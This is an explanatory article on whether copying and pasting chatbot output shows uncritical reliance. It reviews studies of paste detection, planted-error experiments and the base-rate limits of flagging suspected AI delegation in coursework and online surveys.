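# Copying and pasting AI output as a sign of uncritical reliance in writing, programming and information tasks

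## What copying can and cannot say about checking

People often copy text, code and answers from generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini straight into their own work. A student might paste a paragraph into an essay, or a programmer might press a key to accept a suggested function. The output is fluent and often right, but it sometimes contains invented facts, faulty code or references to sources that do not exist, and a person who copies it without reading it passes those errors on. Teachers, employers and researchers have therefore come to see copying as a possible sign of uncritical use. They look at copying partly because software can record a paste but not whether the user thought about the text.

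Copying shows only that the user moved text. It takes more evidence to show that they did not check the text, and still more to show that they accepted an error in it.

The worry is older than generative AI. Programmers had long pasted code from question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, and security specialists warned that a flawed snippet could spread into many programs whose authors had never understood it. Students' notes raised a similar concern. Igo and Kiewra, in *How Do High-Achieving Students Approach Web-Based, Copy and Paste Note Taking?*, describe earlier research in which most students pasted large sections of web text into their notes and could later recall little of it. When a note-taking form limited how much they could paste, students chose more selectively and seemed to learn more. LearnLab's *Note-Taking*, a research project's page on online courses, reports a more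 mixed result. A copy-paste tool made no difference to scores on individual tests, but the students who used it appeared to forget more between an immediate test and a delayed one. Both findings concern memory, not whether students accepted errors in what they pasted.

### Terms

Suppose a policy analyst asks a chatbot to summarise a long article, a programmer asks for a function that saves customers' details to a database, and a travel writer asks which South American country has the greatest plant diversity after Brazil. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave the plant question to participants in an experiment. The chatbot sometimes gave the right answer, Colombia, and sometimes a wrong one, Venezuela.

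*Copying* means moving model output into one's own work unchanged. An analyst might paste a summary into a memo, a programmer might accept a suggested function with a keystroke, or a travel writer might retype a chatbot's sentence word for word. *Pasting* means copying by clipboard, which an editor or browser can log as a single event.

*Checking* means reading or testing output, or comparing it with another source, before relying on it. For example, an analyst might compare a summary with the original article, a programmer might run a function on unusual input, and a travel writer might consult a botanical site. Checks vary in thoroughness and can miss the errors they are meant to find.

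*Reliance* is acting on the output, such as by sending the memo, releasing the software or publishing the sentence. *Trust* is an attitude, such as the analyst's belief that chatbots summarise faithfully. People often have one without the other. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A programmer facing a deadline, for example, may release code that she distrusts. A travel writer may look up a chatbot's answer because plants interest him, even though he trusts the chatbot completely.

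*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment on how people work with a chatbot, uses *overreliance* to mean accepting model output that is wrong. Examples include an analyst accepting a summary that reverses a finding, a programmer accepting a function that lets attackers in, and a travel writer accepting "Venezuela" as an answer when it is incorrect. Ibrahim and colleagues also apply the word to handing over a decision that the person ought to have made. This broader usage captures real harms, but it is hard to score because someone must first settle which decisions people ought to keep.

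*Error acceptance*, the measured form of overreliance, means that the model's mistake remains in the final memo, program or article. Researchers often measure it with a *planted error*, a mistake they put into the output on purpose so that they know what to look for. *Later error acceptance* is the same outcome in a task after the one in which the copying was observed.

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. It also warns against treating agreement with an AI system as a full measure of reliance. For example, a travel writer who had always believed the answer was Venezuela agrees with the faulty chatbot, but the chatbot did not change his mind.

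### Text goes in, text comes out

Users copy the text of a task into the prompt, and they copy the model's output into their work. Only the second kind of copying can carry a model's error into the finished product. Pasting an assignment into a chatbot may show that a student has not tried to break the problem down, or it may simply be the most exact way to state it.

In *RelianceScope*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a coding scheme around this separation. They studied the logs of 79 university students who were learning a web programming framework with a chatbot's help, and divided the work into 427 segments, each about one piece of knowledge. For each segment, they separately rated how the student asked for help and how the student used the answer. Copying a request from the instructions or pasting an answer into the editor counted as passive, while asking about a specific error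 or renaming the variables in the chatbot's code counted as active.

In 44% of segments, students were passive both in prompting the chatbot and in using its reply. In 46 segments, about one in nine, they pasted the instructions in and then pasted the answer out. However, the association between the two ratings was statistically detectable but very weak, at 0.092 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means perfect agreement in rank. It is therefore hard to predict what a student did with the reply just from knowing that they pasted in the task, and a count that combines all pastes mixes two different behaviours.

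### Four combinations

Copying and checking can each occur without the other. The table shows the four possible combinations for the travel writer after the chatbot has produced a sentence that names Venezuela.

| | Checks the answer | Does not check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies the sentence** | He pastes it into the article, consults two botanical sites and changes the country to Colombia. | He pastes it and publishes it. Venezuela goes to print. |
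| **Does not copy the sentence** | He reads it, consults the sites and writes a sentence of his own that names Colombia. | He reads it, closes the chat and writes a sentence of his own that names Venezuela. |

A record of pastes shows whether people copied AI output, but the error is relying on that output without checking it. The record would be a good guide to the error only if people who paste mostly skip the check and people who do not paste mostly perform it. Finding out whether they do requires observation, since it does not follow from the definitions.

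A writer who retypes a chatbot's sentence word for word has copied it, although no log will show a paste. Retyping also doesn't guarantee attention. *RelianceScope* classes both pasting the chatbot's code and typing it out character by character as passive. *The Typability Index*, a paper on how hard different texts are to type, cites handwriting research to support the point that transcribing a text makes smaller demands on language and meaning than composing one. If pasting does remove a safeguard, that safeguard is more likely to be rewording or adapting the output than typing it.

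The right-hand column does not always contain an error. If the chatbot had answered Colombia, a writer who skipped the check would have published a true sentence, and nothing in the article would have shown that he hadn't checked. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how much the effect of following a chatbot depends on its accuracy. They gave people reasoning problems and an optional chatbot whose accuracy they secretly controlled. Compared with people who had no chatbot, participants scored 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

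The cases in the left-hand column can also go wrong, since the botanical site may be out of date or the writer may misread it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who opened a larger number of ordinary websites were not measurably more accurate on the questions that the chatbot got wrong. The researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict, so the result may understate how much checking helps with easier ones, but it shows that people can visit a second source and still miss a mistake.

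Inferring copying from an error is just as uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases. The brief shows that the lawyers accepted errors, and it is strong evidence that nobody looked the cases up properly, but it does not show whether the lawyers pasted the citations or typed them.

### Why copying might still be informative

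Users can copy output they have checked, but copying may still be a sign of uncritical reliance, mainly because checking takes effort. Someone who rewrites a model's paragraph has to read it and understand it well enough to put it differently, and may notice a false sentence while doing so. Someone who pastes the paragraph can still check it, but has to decide to spend the extra time.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this decision as a weighing of costs and benefits. In a simple version, a person checks when

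*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the person's estimate of the chance that a check would catch an error, *L* is the loss that the error would cause, and *c* is the cost of the check. If a check takes ten minutes and has a one-in-twenty chance of catching a mistake, it pays only when the mistake would cost more than 200 minutes to put right. By this reckoning it is sensible to paste an unread birthday greeting and reckless to paste an unread table of drug doses, though the two actions would look identical in a log.

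Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was usually wrong one time in five. When people saw only the suggestion, they accepted more wrong ones in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, where checking was easy. In the largest mazes, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions if the system also drew its proposed path, which let them see where it passed through a wall. The drawing made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. People accepted more errors with written directions, which take longer to follow, than with the drawing. They also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

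These results make it hard to regard overreliance as a fixed mental defect. We can learn less from them about copying, because the participants only picked an exit. Incentives also have limits, since a faulty chatbot still lowered people's scores when Shaw and Nave added payments and feedback for each problem.

Psychologists often describe unchecked copying by distinguishing fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Pasting AI output without checking it can look like fast thinking even when the person has deliberately decided that checking isn't worth the effort. Shaw and Nave build on this distinction but acknowledge that it is simplistic and has critics.

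A related idea is *cognitive offloading*, which means using a physical action to reduce the mental work in a task, such as writing a shopping list. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021), 172 students copied arrangements of pictures from one window to another, and half of them had to wait two seconds each time they looked back at the original. Those who had to wait looked back less and performed worse at copying, but remembered the arrangements better in a surprise test.

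Small changes in convenience can alter how much a person takes in, which is the best reason to suspect that one-click pasting matters. Shaw and Nave distinguish offloading from "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the system's judgement with hardly any scrutiny. The distinction is useful, but researchers cannot tell the two apart from a log of pastes.

Checking may also be a habit. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer and a web search button, and used a browser extension to record which sites they visited. Not counting AI tools, 82 people opened websites for every question, and 63 never did. People who reported more trust in chatbots opened these sites less often, and people opened them more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot's answer was correct made no measurable difference. In terms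 of the inequality, people seem to act on their own estimate of *p*, which seems to depend more on their general view of chatbots than on the answer in front of them.

If people carry such habits from task to task, a sign of not checking today might predict that they will accept an error next week. The experiment only partly addresses this possibility. It lasted about twenty minutes and did not record copying, and the researchers asked participants about trust after the questions, when experience with the chatbot could already have influenced their replies.

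In programming, copying may also be the first step in checking the output rather than a substitute for it. People often paste code in order to check it, because the quickest test is to run it.

The value of copying as a warning sign therefore depends on three empirical questions:

1. How often do people copy output without checking it? Where few do, even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms.
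2. How well can anyone detect copying, given that people retype, paraphrase and edit?
3. Do people who copy also accept more of the model's errors, in the same task or in a later one?

Someone who pastes a paragraph that contains a mistake also pastes the mistake, so some link between copying and accepting errors within a single task is almost automatic. A link between copying in one task and accepting errors in a later one would be harder to find, but it would reveal more about the person.

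## How copying is detected

Copying a passage from a chatbot can leave traces on the clipboard, in an editor's record of changes, in saved drafts and in the wording of the finished work. Many of these traces are *process data*, which are time-stamped records of how a person produced a piece of work, such as keystrokes, pastes and saved versions. Most traces do not include the source of the text, so anyone trying to detect copying usually has to infer it.

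### Clipboard events

A paste event is the most direct evidence of copying. When a person pastes into a web page, a script on the page can store the time and the pasted text. Liu and colleagues used a browser extension that logged copies and pastes, along with key presses, scrolling and three-second idle periods. A paste event does not include the source of the text, so a paragraph from ChatGPT and one from the writer's own notes produce the same kind of entry.

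Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tried to infer where pasted text came from by looking at patterns of copying and pasting. They ran a survey on drones and privacy with 250 paid participants recruited through Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Where the survey allowed pasting, 30.7% of responses included at least one copy or paste. People may also copy a word to look it up or move a sentence between boxes, so Xu and Malkin did not treat a single event as evidence of AI use. They flagged participants who copied at least ten words of the survey's text and pasted at least ten words from outside it. They also flagged anyone who pasted at least once for every open-ended question or admitted using AI.

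Sometimes the pasted text showed where it came from. One paste contained the words "Ask ChatGPT", which come from a button that appears when a user selects part of a ChatGPT answer. The participant deleted the words before submitting, so they remained only in the log.

In the same five-minute survey, the clipboard rules flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who used AI, so nobody knows how many of these flags were right. Nobody on Prolific admitted to using AI, but 19 of 49 people on Mechanical Turk did, and the rules had flagged 17 of them. Two researchers who also judged the answers by eye thought that 11 of the flagged participants had written their own, and they suspected six people whom the rules had not flagged.

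Other traces were less useful. A rule based on how often people switched browser tabs matched the flags for 79.9% of participants, but flagging nobody would have matched them for 77%. Speed did not help either. Flagged participants took a median of about ten minutes and the others about six, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

Only 67.4% of flagged participants answered a comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. This difference does not establish that people who copy do not read, because the comparison is largely between two platforms and cannot isolate the effect of copying. Of the 46 flagged participants, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, which had a reputation for careless answers long before chatbots. The chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried all answered the question correctly, so the flagged participants who got it wrong had probably clicked an answer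 themselves.

Clipboard logs miss any output that does not pass through the clipboard, such as a suggestion that a programmer accepts with a keystroke or advice that a user follows by clicking an option. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) linked ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers to records of the studies those workers had completed. In 52.6% of the submissions with AI help, ChatGPT had supplied at least one choice, rating or exact answer, which leaves little or nothing to paste. The chat histories contain the model's answer, but Sehgal and colleagues could not confirm that the worker had used it.

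### Large insertions and missing keystrokes

Many code editors record each change made to a file but not its cause. Researchers then infer pasting from the size of the change, since a keystroke normally adds one character and a paste usually adds many.

Fowles, Falor and colleagues (2026), in *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews*, applied this rule to an introductory programming course at Utah State University. They counted any single edit that inserted more than two characters as a paste. They excluded two-character edits because the students' editor automatically adds a closing bracket when a programmer types an opening one. Jin and colleagues used the same threshold to trigger an extra log entry.

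The rule detects both accepted suggestions and clipboard pastes, which is useful because both are copying. It also detects code that a student moves within a program, and it cannot distinguish code copied from an AI system from code copied from a textbook. Fowles and colleagues could not read the code to tell these cases apart, because the university had removed the characters from the logs to protect students' privacy and left only the counts.

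They calculated the pasted share of each submission as

pasted characters / (pasted characters + typed characters)

The overall share rose from 61.0% in autumn 2024, when the course banned AI tools, to 68.1% in autumn 2025, when it allowed them. Students pasted about as often as before, but in larger chunks. Fowles and colleagues reasonably read the increase as a sign of more AI use. However, the share itself does not measure how much of the code AI wrote, since it was already 61.0% under the ban. Some of that pasting may have been forbidden AI use, and some must have been ordinary editing.

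In online surveys, researchers can compare the length of an answer with the number of keys the participant pressed. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) built a tool to do this and used it in three studies with 928 Prolific participants. A script flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answers. The researchers then compared the keystrokes with the final answer by hand to judge whether each flagged person could have typed it. About 9% of participants submitted answers they probably had not typed, despite measures to discourage this.

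Asher and colleagues describe such answers as consistent with AI assistance or another form of outsourcing, because missing keystrokes are not enough to identify who or what wrote the text. Other evidence makes outsourcing more likely than innocent drafting in a word processor. The flagged participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the rest, were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, and answered questionnaires less consistently. These are differences between groups, so an honest person could still be among those flagged.

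### Saved versions

When software saves only periodic copies of a document, researchers can compare each copy with the previous one and count the characters added and removed.

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, collected records of this kind from 243 people, most of them computer science students, who had 35 minutes to solve programming tasks on a website. Some worked without AI, some saw suggested code as they typed and could accept it with the Tab key, and some could ask a chatbot in a side window. The site saved the whole program every 15 seconds, logged every accepted suggestion and every time someone copied code from the chatbot, and blocked pasting from outside the site. From these logs, researchers can tell which intervals between saves involved AI output.

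Most saved drafts come without such logs, so comparing them shows only the net change. Suppose a program grew by 200 characters between two saves. Students in a 2019 programming course typically left 0.176 seconds between keystrokes. At that pace, a person typing without stopping would add about 85 characters in 15 seconds and about 255 in 45 seconds. An addition of 200 characters would therefore suggest a paste if the saves were 15 seconds apart, but not if they were 45 seconds apart. Comparing saves also can't reveal text that someone pasted and deleted between them.

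Even an exact count of copies is hard to interpret. In the study by Mozannar and colleagues, rates of accepting and copying code reflected how helpful programmers found the AI system, but not necessarily how well they performed.

### The origin of each character

An editor with a built-in AI assistant can record whether the user or the model wrote each character. *CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) used such an editor to record 63 paid writers as they wrote 830 stories and 615 short essays with GPT-3, an early large language model. When a writer pressed the Tab key, the editor offered up to five suggestions and, if the writer chose one, added it to the end of the text. Because the log labels each insertion, researchers can replay a session and follow every character to the finished piece. They can then calculate the exact share of inserted model output that remains in the finished text,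 called *survival*.

In a study by Lee and colleagues, the average piece was 418 words long, and writers typed 72.6% of it themselves. They accepted a suggestion 72.3% of the time. That rate may not reflect what people do by choice, since the researchers had instructed them to collaborate with the system.

The labels record who entered the text, not who came up with the idea. One writer accepted a sentence that introduced a character called Dr. John, then kept typing the name in later passages. The editor labelled those later mentions as the writer's own work. In the stories, about 13% of accepted suggestions introduced a new name, and writers reused about a fifth of these names.

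The labels also do not show whether the writer read the suggestion. Another participant accepted a sentence containing the misspelling "emminent" and then corrected the spelling. Nearly every character of the sentence would count as surviving model output, even though the writer had read it closely enough to find a mistake.

### Overlap with the model's answer

If researchers have the model's answer and the finished work but no record of the process, they can compare the wording. Let *M* be the set of distinct words in the model's passage and *W* the set of distinct words in the finished work. Two common measures are

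Jaccard similarity = words in both *M* and *W* / words in either *M* or *W*

containment = words in both *M* and *W* / words in *M*

Suppose a chatbot gives a travel writer the false sentence "Venezuela has more plant species than any country except Brazil", which has ten distinct words. The table shows four things he might do with it.

| Finished work | Words shared | Distinct words in either | Jaccard similarity | Containment |
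|---|---|---|---|---|
| A note that reads "Pack light" and then gives the sentence unchanged | 10 | 12 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| An article of 500 distinct words that includes the sentence unchanged | 10 | 500 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| The sentence alone, with "Venezuela" corrected to "Colombia" | 9 | 11 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| "Only Brazil beats Venezuela for plant diversity" | 3 | 14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

In one example, a writer copies a whole AI-generated sentence into a short note and a long article. Jaccard similarity is 0.83 for the note but 0.02 for the article, because its denominator includes every distinct word in the finished work. Containment divides only by the length of the AI's passage, so it is 1.00 for both. This makes containment better for detecting a paragraph copied into a long report.

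Neither measure shows whether the mistake remains. The corrected sentence scores high on both, while the reworded sentence, which still contains the mistake, scores low.

Two texts on the same subject share some words by chance, so a similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline from people who did not see the AI's text. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.108 between an AI suggestion and the work of people who saw it, compared with 0.093 for people who did not.

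Containment has a similar weakness when it uses single words, because a long article will include "has", "more" and "than" anyway. Longer strings make chance matches rarer. The Venezuela sentence has 63 characters, including spaces, and contains 44 overlapping strings of 20 characters. An unrelated article is unlikely to include any of them. However, small edits then have a large effect. Changing one letter in the middle of the sentence breaks 20 of the 44 strings and lowers containment to 55%.

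### A comparison of prose and code

In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) combined several of these methods. They asked whether the size and timing of additions could separate ordinary AI use from *wholesale delegation*, which means pasting most of a piece of work from a model and making only cosmetic edits. They reanalysed the CoAuthor and RealHumanEval records and compared them with 5.1 million keystrokes from 487 students who took a programming course in 2019, before AI systems could do such coursework.

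Their main unit for prose was the *burst*, a run of text production that ends when the writer pauses for at least two seconds. In the 2019 student records, half of all bursts were about six characters or shorter, and 95% were 38 or shorter. Only 0.2% of the records contained an insertion of more than 100 characters, whereas Fowles and colleagues found a pasted share of 61.0% in 2024. The two figures use different thresholds and cannot be compared directly, but they suggest that large pastes had become much more common.

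In CoAuthor, AI insertions averaged 67.8 characters and the same writers' own bursts averaged 35.7. Davalos and Zhang used geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very long bursts. The difference was consistent across sessions, with an average 1.13 times its standard deviation. The two distributions still overlapped a good deal, and AI insertions were longer than the writer's 95th-percentile burst in only 19% of sessions.

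The size of the difference also depends on how long a gap in typing must be to count as a pause. A half-second threshold, which cuts typing into shorter bursts, raises the figure from 1.13 to 3.73, while a three-second threshold lowers it to 0.52.

The contrast was sharper in code. The 45 programmers with suitable records added an average of 188 characters in intervals that included AI output and 51 in other intervals. The 188 characters can include code the programmer typed in the same interval.

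#### What happened to the text afterwards

Writers kept about 93% of the characters in the AI text they accepted in their final documents, slightly more than the 90% they kept of their own typing. Programmers kept much less. They left only 14% of accepted code suggestions intact and discarded 62% entirely. They left none of the passages they copied from the chatbot fully intact and discarded 81% of them.

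Davalos and Zhang suggest that people have to check code because it can fail when they run it, whereas a false sentence produces no error message. This is plausible, but the survival figure for prose is a share of characters, while the figure for code is a share of whole suggestions, which Davalos and Zhang tracked with strings of 20 characters. If a writer accepts ten suggestions of 100 characters each and changes seven characters in every one, 93% of the text survives by the prose measure, but no suggestion survives intact by the code measure.

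The difference in measurement probably does not explain the whole gap, since a suggestion that a programmer deletes completely would count as lost by either measure. Other differences could contribute. CoAuthor capped suggestions at 30 tokens (roughly 20 English words), and writers chose them from a list. RealHumanEval logged the moment someone copied code from the chatbot, so some of the "discarded" code may never have reached the program.

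The 93% figure therefore describes short suggestions that writers had selected, not long answers they had pasted. It also does not show that writers failed to check the suggestions. After accepting one, they paused for a median of 2.8 seconds, about 19 times their usual gap between keystrokes. They may have spent that time reading, and may have kept the text because it was what they wanted.

#### Simulated delegation

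No public dataset records people delegating whole pieces of work, so Davalos and Zhang simulated such records. They generated 400 writing sessions in which one to three pasted blocks made up 90% to 98% of the document. Each simulated writer then paused as if to read and changed 3% to 12% of the characters at a pace taken from a real writer. They also generated 150 programming records in which one or two large blocks appeared early and small edits followed.

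They described each writing session with eight numbers:

- the largest, median and 95th-percentile burst
- the variation in burst length
- the median time between keystrokes
- the rate of pauses
- the share of text deleted
- the ratio of finished text to all text produced

For programming, they used seven similar measures based on the changes between saved versions, including the share of all inserted code that was added in the largest change. None of the measures required knowing which text came from a model.

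| Median value | Little or no AI | Ordinary AI use | Simulated delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose: largest burst, in characters | 242 | 167 | 1,477 |
| Prose: long pauses per 100 logged events | 1.5 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Code: share of inserted code in the largest change | 8% | 8% | 82% |
| Code: deletion ratio | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

Davalos and Zhang then trained *random forests* to sort the sessions into these three groups. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, in this case 300. Each tree classifies a session through a series of simple tests, such as whether the largest burst exceeds a certain length. They trained the forests on four-fifths of the sessions, tested them on the remaining fifth and repeated the process until they had tested every session.

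They scored the results with F1, which combines two rates. *Precision* is the share of flagged sessions that the detector was right to flag, and *recall* is the share of delegated sessions that it caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The forests scored 0.998 at detecting simulated delegation in prose and 0.997 in code (a perfect score is 1). They mistook one of 1,447 real writing sessions and one of 219 real programming records for delegation.

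They were much worse at separating ordinary AI use from work with little or no AI. In code, F1 was 0.701 for ordinary AI use and 0.590 for work without AI. In prose, the scores were 0.940 and 0.610, but labelling every real writing session as ordinary AI use would score about 0.93 for that group, because most of the sessions were ordinary AI use.

Davalos and Zhang acknowledge that the near-perfect scores for delegation also result partly from their definition. They defined delegation as the arrival of a few huge blocks, then tested whether a classifier could find sessions with huge blocks. The result shows that quite coarse records would be enough to reveal delegation if people delegate in this way, but not how many people do so or how well the method would work on real students.

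Some evidence suggests that typing patterns can reveal copying. In research on people who typed out finished essays, they worked in long, linear stretches with short pauses and few revisions, and a classifier distinguished their keystrokes from those of people composing essays with 99% accuracy. But these participants had been told to transcribe, and timing records cannot reliably separate composing from retyping in general.

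### How often a flag is right

Davalos and Zhang also tried a much simpler detector that flags any writing session with a burst of more than 511 characters. It caught 97% of the simulated delegation and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the real sessions. Even with these rates, the chance that a flag is right depends on the *base rate*, which is how common delegation is in the group being checked.

If *b* is the base rate, the share of flags that are right is

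0.97 × *b* / (0.97 × *b* + 0.017 × (1 − *b*))

The table applies this formula to 10,000 sessions.

| Base rate of delegation | Delegated sessions flagged | Other sessions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 485 of 500 | about 162 of 9,500 | 75% |
| 1% | 97 of 100 | about 168 of 9,900 | 37% |
| 0.4% | about 39 of 40 | about 169 of 9,960 | 19% |

At a base rate of 1%, nearly two in three flags would be for people who had not delegated their work. The detector is equally accurate in every row, but when delegation is rare, there are far more sessions without delegation to flag by mistake.

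Such low rates can occur in practice. Sehgal and colleagues found AI help in 1.00% of 712,930 submissions to online studies. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of these cases, and without those workers the rate was 0.40%. Delegation was presumably even rarer, since 40% of the submissions with AI help involved only one exchange with ChatGPT. These were paid research studies, and students writing essays may behave very differently.

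The base rate must also use the same unit as the detector. In the same data, 68% of workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study. Treating that figure as the chance that a particular submission involved AI would overestimate the chance almost seventyfold. The base rate can also be so high that even a mediocre detector would usually be right, as in a group like Xu and Malkin's Mechanical Turk sample, where the rules flagged 83.7% of people.

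If 1% of sessions involved delegation, and the random forest caught all of them while flagging only one in 1,447 other sessions, more than 90% of its flags would be right. That looks better than the simple rule, but the estimate is too fragile to use against a student because it rests on a single wrongly flagged session and on simulated delegation.

### Innocent causes of large insertions

An honest writer can produce a record that looks like delegation. Davalos and Zhang mention people who draft in another program, dictate, resume work they did offline or paste in a teacher's template. Fast typing could also trigger the 511-character rule. At the typical speed in the CoAuthor sessions with ordinary AI use, a writer would reach the threshold by typing for about 74 seconds without a two-second pause.

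Xu and Malkin think few survey participants draft their answers elsewhere, because browsers check spelling. That is reasonable for a five-minute survey but less so for an essay, which a student may write in a word processor over several days and then paste into the course website.

The 1.7% rate of false flags probably understates this problem. It comes from paid writers who spent about 11 minutes writing in the editor that recorded them and had little reason to draft elsewhere. If 5% of honest students pasted in their own drafts, and 5% of all sessions were delegated to AI, only about half of the flags would be correct.

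Repeated flags are limited evidence of AI use, because a student who always drafts in a word processor, or who dictates because of a disability, will also trigger the detector every time. They could still identify the few people who account for most AI use, which is why Sehgal and colleagues recommend looking for patterns across studies.

False flags may also affect some groups more than others, since pauses and bursts of typing differ between people writing in their first and second languages. Davalos and Zhang therefore recommend measuring error rates for different groups before using such a system. They also recommend telling students what the software logs and showing them the timeline the teacher sees. In their view, a flag can justify a conversation about how the student produced the work, but it cannot prove misconduct.

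## An experiment linking copying to planted errors

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that people who copy more from a chatbot also accept more of its errors. They recorded 77 people working with a chatbot that gave planted errors, then searched the logs for behaviour associated with high error scores. Frequent copying and pasting was one of the five patterns they found. However, this result is hard to interpret because someone who pastes more text from a faulty chatbot also pastes more of its errors, even if they read as carefully as everyone else.

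### The tasks and their scores

The participants came from two universities, were 22 years old on average and received $25 for about an hour and a half. They worked online at their own computers. The left half of the screen showed the task, and the right half had a search engine and a chatbot running on GPT-4, a model from 2023. Liu and colleagues told participants to use the chatbot and warned that they might cut the pay of anyone who did not take the work seriously. Each task had a 15-minute limit, and the researchers set the difficulty so that people would need the chatbot to finish in time.

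The three tasks called for different kinds of checking. In the first, participants could check the chatbot's answers only against their own knowledge. They ranked 15 items by their importance for survival, once for a crash on the moon and once for a desert, with the chatbot's help in only one round. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking and argued for it. For example, experts put matches last on the moon, where there is no air for them to burn, but the planted ranking put them third. It also moved water from second place to thirteenth.

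For each round, *S* is the average number of places between the participant's rank for an item and the experts' rank. The overreliance score compares the two rounds:

*D* = *S* with the chatbot − *S* without it

score = (*D* − smallest *D*) / (largest *D* − smallest *D*)

The smallest *D* belongs to the participant whom the chatbot harmed least, and the largest to the one it harmed most. A score of 0 therefore means only that nobody did better on this measure, and a person with that score may still have accepted some errors.

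In the second task, participants summarised a 700-word article about sneezing and could check the chatbot's summary against it. The chatbot's output contained 11 planted errors, such as writing that a sneeze flushes out cells when the article said particulates.

score = planted errors left in the summary / 11

In the third task, participants planned a trip to Copenhagen and could search the web to check the chatbot's answers. The 20 planted errors included wrong admission prices and attractions that are not in the city. GPT-4 also scored the finished plans by checking them for these errors.

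score = planted errors left in the plan / 20

In all three tasks, the researchers instructed the chatbot to stand by its errors if a participant questioned them. The errors carried over into people's answers, and their rankings were significantly worse with the chatbot than without it.

### From event logs to patterns

The simplest analysis would have been to count each person's pastes and compare the count with their score. Liu and colleagues instead looked for sequences of actions that recurred across people, which can pick up behaviour that nobody thought to count. They worked in six steps:

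1. A browser extension logged each person's actions. After discarding incomplete logs, the researchers had 62 for the ranking task, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip.
2. They merged very small events, such as single keystrokes, into longer actions. They then described each action with 37 numbers, which covered its type, its time, the page it happened on and details such as the length of a paste.
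3. They cut each session into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, with a new window starting every second. Every window received the person's score for the whole task.
4. They trained *autoencoders*, which are neural networks that learn to compress data and then rebuild it. The compressed version of each window was a list of 64 numbers. There were 18 autoencoders, one for each combination of three tasks and six window lengths.
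5. A clustering algorithm grouped windows with similar compressed versions, which produced 154 clusters.
6. Two filters removed unreliable clusters. The researchers divided the windows into a training set and a test set, and kept a cluster only if the scores of its training and test windows did not differ significantly and their averages were less than 0.15 apart.

The filters left 54 clusters. In 18 of these, scores were significantly higher or lower than in the remaining windows for the same task and window length. The other 36 showed no clear difference. Liu and colleagues then read the 20 most typical windows in each cluster and compared them with what participants had written about their strategies.

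The filters are less strict than they may seem. In the trip task, a gap of 0.15 equals three planted errors. A small cluster can also pass the first filter because it has too few windows to reveal a difference. Both filters are convincing only if the training and test windows come from different people, since all windows from one person's task have the same score.

The overlap between windows is a bigger concern. A full 15-minute task produces 841 windows of 60 seconds, and each shares 59 seconds with the next. One bout of pasting can therefore appear in dozens of windows. An ordinary significance test treats the windows as independent observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

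### Five patterns

| Pattern | Task | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Pasted repeatedly without editing | Pasted less, and typed or deleted text before or after |
| Reading the task first | Summary and trip | Did not show this pattern | Scrolled through the task page near the start |
| Going back to the chatbot | Ranking | Looked at the chatbot's answer for each item | Read the answer, then ranked many items in a row |
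| Moving around the page | Summary | Scrolled quickly, then copied or pasted a long passage | Placed the cursor precisely and changed particular words |
| Pausing before a prompt | Ranking | Paused, then wrote and rewrote a question to the chatbot | Did not show this pattern |

In the trip task, high scorers typically made five or six copy or paste actions in a 60-second window, often moving a whole paragraph at a time. Low scorers made one to three and sometimes edited the text afterwards. These rates come from windows that the algorithm grouped together partly because they contained pasting, so they are not averages over the whole 15 minutes.

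The actions also include copying in both directions, since Liu and colleagues describe users highlighting and copying text on either the task page or the chatbot page, then pasting it on the other. Some of the five or six actions may therefore have been pasting the instructions into a prompt, which cannot bring an error into the plan. Separating these two behaviours, as Jin and colleagues did, would have helped here.

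The number of people who showed the pattern is unclear because the paper gives 32 in its summary table and 36 in its text. Both figures are more than half of the 60 people with usable trip logs, but neither shows how many of them had high scores.

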